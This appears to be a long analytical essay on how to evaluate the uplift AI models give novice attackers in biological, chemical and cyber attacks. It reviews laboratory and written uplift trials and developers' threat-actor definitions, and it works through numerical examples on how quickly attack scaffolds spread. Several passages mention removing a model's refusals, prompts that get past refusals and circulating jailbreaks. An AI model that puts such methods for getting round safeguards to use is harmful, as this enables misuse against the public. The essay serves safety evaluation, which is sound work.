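Someone who downloads an AI attack framework can attack a network from the same computer, but a biological or chemical weapon has to be physically made, and no scaffold supplies the materials, equipment or hands-on skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done laboratory work, argues that an untrained person's main obstacle in biology is often skill rather than knowledge.

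Feedback is also slower in the laboratory. The JadePuffer agent corrected its mistakes in seconds, but a laboratory attempt can take days or weeks, and better software doesn't shorten that time. The user also has to notice what went wrong and describe it to the model, which has no direct view of the bench.

Finally, investigators observe very few attempts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) cites a database of plots by non-state actors. It contains 89 biological plots in which the plotters apparently intended to release an agent. They used one in 23 of these plots, and none caused 100 or more casualties. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 resulted in an agent being used and 11 caused at least 100 casualties. By comparison, ransomware gangs claimed about 31 victims a day in the third quarter of 2026. Even if AI doubled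 the number of biological plots, investigators might need years to detect the increase.

Suspicious use of a model is easier to observe than an attack, but so far it provides no useful date for when elicitation techniques reach low-skill actors. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, and all five involved scientists.

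### What the trials with novices found

Without a record of attacks, the best evidence comes from uplift trials. Two from February 2026 seem to disagree.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of written and coding tasks related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a data company, or SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Of the 57 participants, ten had no science background and alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one task under one of the two conditions.

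Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with models still got most answers wrong, but the questions were so hard that these novices beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores. Models gave no advantage on one long virology task. Every participant had received the key published paper for that task, so they probably didn't need a model's help to find it.

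*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran for the research organisation Active Site. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models without safety filters. The participants worked unaided in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was how many completed a sequence of three tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

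The models may still have helped despite this result, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

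A trial that counts only the people who complete every task can miss a real benefit. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three tasks, independently. The chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If a model raises each chance to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises to 12.5%. With about 76 people in each group, roughly five would complete all three without the model and ten with it, a difference that a trial could easily miss.

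### Why written and laboratory results can differ

Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has to notice a problem, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Some of what novices need is also hard to put into words, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

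But participants' lack of practical skill explains less of the result than it first seemed to. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the trial's records with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at a task that began with planning on a computer. Sixty participants with access to models got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 participants completed the task, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle.

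The participants' notebooks show that, in their last attempt, 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56. The higher figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do, because people who planned correctly may also have been better at practical work. Still, wrong advice from the models was evidently part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

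The trial therefore shows what models could do for novices in mid-2025. It is evidence against applying the strongest earlier claims to novices at that time, such as Brent and McKelvey's (2025) argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. It is much weaker evidence about novices with current models, or about people with some training.

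### Whether the participants knew how to elicit

Neither trial varied the quality of elicitation, which estimating the delay would require. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of general training before assigning them to groups, covering how to write prompts, use images and documents, and deal with invented answers. Even so, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image. On the one task where the researchers could check, heavier users did no better than lighter ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate or to predict what happens when people build further scaffolds and tools around the models.

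Zhang and colleagues mention no such training in their methods, although some participants had experience with prompting. Their results show that novices used the models badly. On a test of molecular biology methods, models working alone scored 49%, while novices with access to models scored 25%. The models working alone were given only the question, with no expert scaffold, so many novices would probably have scored higher by pasting the question into a good model and copying its answer. Not knowing when to trust the model seems to have hurt them more than lacking any advanced technique, and a new scaffold would help with that only if novices no longer had to make that decision.

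Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, wrote for METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. Righetti added that other developers could take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial that ends before those tools appear can't measure their effect, and repeating one is slow. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. To measure the elicitation gap for novices, researchers would need a third group using the same model in a well-built scaffold.

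### Which actors the Threshold Exceedance Framework tests

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, developed their framework in July 2026 partly because earlier trials had defined novices in different ways. For biology and chemistry, they count as novices only people who have completed at least one relevant college-level course but not a degree in the field. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds a similar level of expertise in several companies' risk thresholds.

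Gupta and colleagues exclude people with no relevant education because such people can't turn a model's instructions into physical action and face obstacles at every stage of an attack, so even a very capable model adds little risk. They set no minimum education for nuclear weapons because introductory courses hardly help with smuggling, which they consider the main danger.

They exclude more skilled people because these could already plan or carry out an attack, so testing them would confuse existing ability with the model's contribution. This argument is weak for a randomised trial, where existing ability should be about equal in both groups and therefore cancel out. Their better reason is that most safety policies focus on whether a model creates new attackers, which a test of experts doesn't measure. Excluding experts still leaves open how much models help people who are already dangerous.

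In the study that accompanied the framework, 527 participants wrote attack plans with or without a pre-release model. Experts marked the plans without knowing which were written with the model's help. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the marking scale, both for participants who had the model from the start and for those who used it to revise a plan. No measure in biology or chemistry met this standard, even though the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases and 69% of the chemistry cases.

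Written work doesn't always show uplift either. Zhang and colleagues marked answers to particular problems, whereas these experts also judged whole plans, which can fail because of one missing step. The models and participants also differed. This is most of the evidence on chemistry, because the laboratory trials that Gupta and colleagues list were all in biology.

### Whether the floor of skill will stay fixed

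Whether an unskilled person can act on instructions depends partly on how good the instructions are. If models explain each step better and handle confused questions better, people below the framework's minimum may be able to follow the instructions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poor prompts better.

The practical skills may also be less of an obstacle than the framework assumes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and their SecureBio colleagues estimate that manual laboratory techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years, but they argue that the simplest harmful projects don't require this skill. In Active Site's trial, 55% of the participants without models succeeded at the cell culture task, far more than the researchers had expected. The two SecureBio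 analyses are not fully independent of each other. Jia and colleagues do not claim that basic laboratory skills immediately equip someone to develop a weapon, a caveat that Turner (2026) reprints in *October 2026 links*.

Gupta and colleagues do not answer the objection directly, although they expect to recalibrate their thresholds and scoring as models improve. One could also defend the fixed minimum as an early warning. If better tools make weapons work easier for unskilled people, those just above the minimum should probably benefit first, and repeated tests would detect their improvement. This defence fails if people below the minimum improve faster because they have more to gain. Including a small group of people below the minimum in each test would show whether they do.

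Another justification for the minimum doesn't depend on unskilled people being harmless. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, testing only complete beginners would underestimate how much a model can help a slightly better-prepared attacker.

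### Which delays carry over

An evaluator can reuse the cyber estimate for the spread of general prompting and agent methods. A person interested in biology gets an improved commercial assistant on the same day as a programmer, and can download the same public scaffolds. The fast estimate of about 11 weeks is therefore a reasonable starting point for a general scaffold, though it carries all the uncertainty it had for hacking. Someone working alone may hear about a new method later than a criminal on a busy forum. Scaffolds designed for biology could take even longer to reach them, because fewer people have a reason to repackage them for beginners.

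The time needed to complete a cyberattack does not indicate how long a biological or chemical attack would take. Some ARTEX users gained privileged access to a network within hours. In the Active Site trial, about 94% of participants had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks, even though they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. Better models should shorten the planning and prevent some wasted attempts, but no trial has measured how long the whole process would take.

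A given uplift in the laboratory also does not produce an equal increase in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The slower pace also gives the developer of a closed model more time to interfere. An attacker who needs advice for months has to avoid detection that whole time, and may lose access partway through.

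## Choosing the actor an evaluation should assume

To use an estimate of the delay, an evaluator must turn it into a test plan that specifies who operates the model, which tools and how much money they have, and how many attempts they get. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers openly state such assumptions, including the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and cover attackers ranging from novices to advanced groups.

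### The attackers that companies name

James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies as of April 2026. (This is not the Zhang of the biology trial.) The table below follows Zhang except in the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI. The Anthropic entry uses the company's newer *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The OpenAI entry uses the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements.

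| Company and date of policy | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree; for new kinds of weapon, a well-resourced team | No attacker named |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and later | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; for new kinds of threat, an expert | Small organisations |
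| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells of low or moderate skill, up to a well-resourced group of highly skilled people | No attacker named, but a comparison with work that takes expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | From people with a science or engineering education to experts with PhDs | From low-skilled actors to well-resourced experts |
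| Amazon, February 2025 | People who are not experts in the subject | A moderately skilled person with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |

Most of these descriptions are too vague to design a test from. One team could read "well-resourced" as $100,000 and another as $10 million, and both could believe they were following the policy. Anthropic has become more specific. Its threshold for new kinds of weapon used to refer to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic revised that threshold in May 2026. The current policy gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The policy has no threshold for hacking, which Anthropic covers in a separate compliance framework.

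Magic, a smaller company, gave the most detailed hacking profile in Zhang's survey, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Zhang also points out that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published nothing of the kind, although they cannot recall a model after releasing it.

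Google DeepMind has updated its policy since the version in the table, and the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains the two main changes. The company now begins to assess some risks before they reach the critical level, and it has raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Security standards like this one address people who might steal a model. Most low-skill actors don't need to steal a model because they can subscribe to it or download it, so an evaluator testing for misuse should not assume that the actor resembles a model thief.

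### How much elicitation the policies promise

OpenAI aims "to approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Its testers use the model's strongest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testers should also train the model further. Under Microsoft's policy, as Zhang quotes it, resources for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors".

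The two rules can lead to different tests. Suppose a criminal has $500 and a free AI attack framework. Under OpenAI's rule, testers would use a scaffold at least as good as the framework, regardless of what the criminal could have built alone. Under Microsoft's rule, the choice of scaffold depends on what testers count as a resource. If they count only money, staff and computing power, they will leave out the framework, because the criminal paid nothing for the expert work that went into it. If they also count software published by others, the two tests will be similar.

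Outsiders have little evidence that companies follow either rule. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17%, and a company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored only 39%. These scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what their testers did, and several of the policies have changed since.

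The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is more favourable to Anthropic and credits it with strong elicitation, but in evaluations of autonomous research and scheming, not of misuse by outsiders. The index also recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

### RAND's tiers and Zhang's attributes

RAND sorted attackers into five tiers for a study of how to protect a model's parameters from theft. As Zhang summarises them, the first tier is amateurs, the second is professionals looking for an easy opportunity, and the third is criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth is routine operations by the world's leading hacking institutions, and the fifth is the top-priority operations of the best of those institutions. RAND describes each tier by its people, knowledge, equipment, money and time. The second tier, for example, is one person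 proficient in information security who has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

A tier is quick to use, but it fixes all these qualities at once. It has no place for a rich beginner or a penniless expert. Zhang's alternative rates six attributes separately, each on a scale of four or five steps:

| Attribute | Lowest step | Highest step |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writes prompts in existing products | Does what the field had thought impossible |
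| Prior knowledge of the subject | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The steps for money are based on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in today's dollars. The steps for time have weaker support. Zhang based them on how long terrorists spent planning and how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed, and acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack.

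Two of Zhang's examples show why separate ratings help. Describing both actors as "moderately capable" would probably lead to the same test for each, but they need different ones. The first is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone for months with less than $1,000. The student already knows the subject, so the test should measure how well the model helps with planning, and the participants should be trained biologists. The second is a gang of five that has more money and more experience with AI but knows little about its targets and wants results within a week. Its test should measure how much the model speeds up research on a target.

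The steps can be hard to apply. Zhang places the student on the second step for technical sophistication, which requires running one's own model, but describes the student as having little experience beyond ordinary consumer products.

A bigger problem is Zhang's advice to match the elicitation to the user's technical sophistication. A test for the least skilled users might include only prompts that get past refusals, with scaffolds and further training reserved for tests of expert users. The test for a person who can only type a goal into somebody else's copy of ARTEX would then include no scaffold. Zhang's scheme could list such a tool under infrastructure, since open-source software counts as publicly available, and Zhang asks evaluators to declare which scaffolds they supply. But the infrastructure entry covers only what is available when the evaluator fills it in.

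RAND's tiers have the same limitation. An amateur can do more damage once a better framework comes out, but stays in the same tier. Neither scheme accounts for how an attacker's tools will change after the model's release, and those changes are the reason to estimate the delay.

### Rating the user and the tools separately

An evaluator can deal with this by giving every profile two independent ratings, one for what the user knows and one for the quality of the elicitation, with a date attached to the second. A profile can then be a novice with expert-made tools. Two kinds of user and two levels of elicitation give four tests:

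| | Default product | Best public elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | What most low-skill actors can do on release day | What they can do once the public methods have spread |
| Expert | What a skilled person gets with little effort | What a skilled attacker can already do |

The main argument for assessing an actor's software and judgement separately is that software spreads faster, and a single skill rating hides this difference. A framework can reach thousands of people within weeks, but the knowledge needed to notice that it has failed can't spread that quickly.

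There is also some evidence that skill alone no longer predicts who is dangerous. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. Orchestration presumably means how well an attacker combines models and tools into a larger operation. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports the company's stronger claim that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills. The account analysis covers only people Anthropic caught, so it may underrate the skill of those who escaped notice.

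Novices use good tools badly, as the logs Cisco Talos studied and the written biology trial both showed. An evaluator who assumes that a novice gets everything out of an expert's scaffold will therefore overestimate the danger, and a developer may restrict a useful model unnecessarily.

This objection is sound against the shortcut of having specialists run the scaffold and reporting the result as what a novice could do. It is much weaker when real novices use the scaffold, because their mistakes then lower the score. Those mistakes are also a reason to keep the two ratings separate. A new version of a framework can prevent some of them without any change in the users, so the evaluator then needs to repeat only the tests with that framework.

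The findings of Anthropic and Cisco Talos are also compatible. Orchestration may well be a skill few attackers have today, and an attack framework is a way to give it to the rest.

### A procedure for choosing the profile

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting with the decision that the evaluation is meant to inform. The evaluator then describes the threat, works out which abilities the attackers lack, and sets the level at which the model's help becomes dangerous. People should agree on that level before they see any results, since they will otherwise argue about it afterwards. With the delay included, the procedure has seven steps:

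1. Fix the harm and the threshold. In Gekker and colleagues' example, software developers employed at a power plant or similar site use a model to attack it from inside. The threshold is code that spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts.
2. Write down how long the model will be in service and what access people will have to it.
3. List the scaffolds that are public now, and those likely to reach low-skill actors while the model is in service.
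4. Set a budget and a number of attempts that fit both the attacker and the target. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects what an attacker can sustain, and the answer also depends on whether the target locks attackers out.
5. Test novices and experts, each with the default product and with the best public elicitation. They should have internet access if real attackers would, and time to get used to the equipment before the clock starts.
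6. Add a margin for methods that will arrive later and for error in the measurements.
7. Name the events that will force a retest.

The third step requires calculating a cut-off week for publication. If a model is in service for L weeks and a published technique takes S weeks to become common among low-skill actors, they will have it while the model is in service only if somebody publishes it by week L − S. With L = 26 and the fast estimate of S = 11, the cut-off is week 15.

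Some techniques are still private on release day. If specialists first used one of them a weeks before the release, and such techniques stay private for P weeks, it becomes public in week P − a. It belongs on the list if P − a ≤ L − S, or

a ≥ P + S − L

With the median private period of 26 weeks, a must be at least 26 + 11 − 26 = 11 for a model with a six-month life, so testers should include any private technique they know of that specialists have been using for 11 weeks or more. For a model in service for a year, the minimum is −15, so even techniques that specialists first use up to 15 weeks after the release could matter. Nobody can list those in advance, so the margin has to cover them. The formula is only a rough guide because P is so uncertain.

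### A hosted model in service for six months

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the price of a run. A developer plans to sell access to a model for 26 weeks and then withdraw it. The harm is a break-in at a small company with ordinary defences. The assumed attacker works alone, has a month and can spend $500. A run costs about $10, roughly what AISI paid for 50 million tokens, so the attacker can afford 50 runs, or five attempts at each of ten companies. The developer and its advisers agree that the model is dangerous if a novice can break into 25% of the practice networks within five attempts.

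| | Default product | Best public scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 6% | 18% |
| Expert | 22% | 40% |

The scaffold triples the novice's success rate, but an expert still does better with the default product than the novice does with the scaffold. An evaluator who rated actors on a single scale of skill would probably have run only two of these tests, the novice with the default product and the expert with the scaffold. The model would look safe in the first and far over the threshold in the second. Neither test shows what a low-skill actor is likely to do with the model by the time it is retired.

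The 18% is the best starting point, but it leaves out scaffolds that will come later. To estimate their effect, the testers give novices the same model in the best public scaffold of six months earlier, and the novices break into 12% of the networks. Six months of progress has therefore multiplied the success rate by 1.5. In week 26, low-skill actors will commonly have the methods that were public in week 15. If progress continues at the same pace, their success rate will then be

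18% × 1.5^(15/26) ≈ 23%

This is just under the threshold. If the testers had assumed that new methods reach everyone at once, they would have allowed for 26 weeks of progress and arrived at 27%, which is over the threshold. The verdict therefore changes if the delay is shorter than about five weeks. The evidence from ARTEX suggests a longer delay, but it is too weak for the developer to rely on alone.

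Sampling error matters even more here. If the 18% came from 100 independent trials, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 27%. The testers can run more trials or treat the threshold as crossed. OpenAI's governance framework describes the second approach, and the company has applied it to models for which it could not rule out a dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an upcoming model.

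Trials with people are expensive, so testers may want to automate most trials, using short instructions like those a novice would write. They would still need some sessions with real novices to check how far the automated results overstate or understate what novices achieve.

Because the model is hosted, the developer has options between full release and no release. It can strengthen the monitoring, shorten the service life or schedule another test. If it retests in week 13, the first margin has to last only until then. By week 13, low-skill actors would commonly have the methods published by week 2, and the same calculation gives about 19%.

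### An open-weight release

If the developer publishes the same model's weights, users can train the model to stop refusing requests and to get better at hacking. Because the weights will remain available indefinitely, low-skill actors will have time to get every technique that specialists now keep private, including the testers' own.

The testers therefore remove the refusals, add light training and use the best scaffold they can build. They also raise the budget from $500 to $5,000, because computing will probably become cheaper while people are still using the model. With this setup, novices break into 34% of the networks and experts into 58%.

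The calculation for later progress doesn't work over two years. Growth of 1.5 times every six months comes to about five times in that period, which would turn 34% into an impossible 172%. Progress on a fixed set of targets slows when only the hard ones are left. The experts' 58% is a better guide to what novices may eventually achieve, since later software could supply much of what an expert now adds. Novices may never reach 58%, but they could also exceed it if new methods outdo today's experts.

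| Part of the profile | Hosted for six months | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| User | A novice | A novice, with today's expert standing in for later novices |
| Access | A subscription, with refusals and monitoring | The weights, with refusals removed |
| Elicitation | Public scaffolds, and those likely to be public by week 15 | The best that the testers can build, plus light training |
| Budget | $500 | $5,000 |
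| Result to compare with the 25% threshold | About 23% | 34% now, with 58% as a guide to later |

Both open-weight results are well over the threshold. The developer can keep the weights private, try to remove the ability before release, or argue that attackers can already do as much with another model. If a rival's open-weight model already gets novices to 31%, the release would add only three percentage points.

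That argument is easy to abuse, since any developer could point to the others. OpenAI's policy conditionally accepts a version of it. The company may relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

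### Events that force a retest

OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and commits to watching for better techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. It also retests a model after significant changes in how it offers the model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Under the governance framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A new public scaffold does not change the model itself, so on a narrow reading this exemption would let the company ignore the scaffold. Another clause suggests otherwise, because it requires an update when something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk.

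Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The regular schedule can be too slow. If somebody publishes a technique the day after a report, low-skill actors could commonly have it in 11 weeks, before the next report is due even on a three-month schedule.

An evaluator should therefore also agree in advance on events that start a new test whatever the date:

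- Somebody publishes or leaks a scaffold that beats the tested one by more than the margin allows for.
- Investigators record malicious use of a scaffold that the testers had assumed only experts would have.
- A reliable way past the model's refusals starts to circulate.
- The developer adds tools, allows longer runs or fine-tuning, cuts the price sharply, or keeps the model in service for longer than planned.

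Testers can easily check the first of these by running the new scaffold automatically on the old tasks and calling in novices only if the score jumps. The tasks also become outdated, and Gekker and colleagues advise that designers of a test suite estimate how long it will stay useful. If a model already solves every task, a better scaffold cannot raise its score, and the testers will miss the improvement.

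For an open-weight model, a retest can only warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

### The cost of each mistake

If an evaluation assumes too weak an attacker, the developer may release a model that does serious harm. If it assumes too strong an attacker, legitimate users lose a useful model, including security staff who would have used it for defence. Gekker and colleagues add that needless restrictions can make people trust evaluators less, and evaluators will need that trust when a real danger appears.

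A simple rule can balance the two. Let p be the probability that low-skill actors will pass the threshold while the model is in service. Let R be the cost of restricting the model needlessly, and M the cost of the misuse that a restriction would have prevented. Restricting is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)R, or

p > R/(R + M)

If the harm from misuse (M) would be four times the harm from a needless restriction (R), the developer should restrict the model when p is above 20%. If it would be 19 times as large, the threshold falls to 5%. M is usually larger for an open-weight model, so a smaller probability is enough to justify restricting it. Nobody can measure R or M precisely, but people who disagree about a release can find out whether they disagree about the probability or about the harms.

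An estimate of the delay can help in planning defences as well as restrictions. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that dangerous abilities which first appear in the most advanced models will later become cheap and widespread, and that controls can't prevent this for long. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare its defences. On this view, the expert results in an evaluation are valuable even when the novice results are reassuring. In the hosted example, network owners can treat the experts' 40% as a warning of what less skilled attackers may be able to do later.

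A developer can lengthen the buffer by giving defenders access first. As Zhang notes, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from public release in 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and offered restricted access instead. The delay helps only if defenders can finish their work in time. An 11-week buffer is long enough for a company that installs security updates within six weeks, but probably not for a hospital that has to replace old equipment. Warnings also reach attackers, who learn which abilities are worth looking for. Evaluators can reduce that risk by giving the technical details to defenders privately and publishing only what kind of attack to expect and roughly when.
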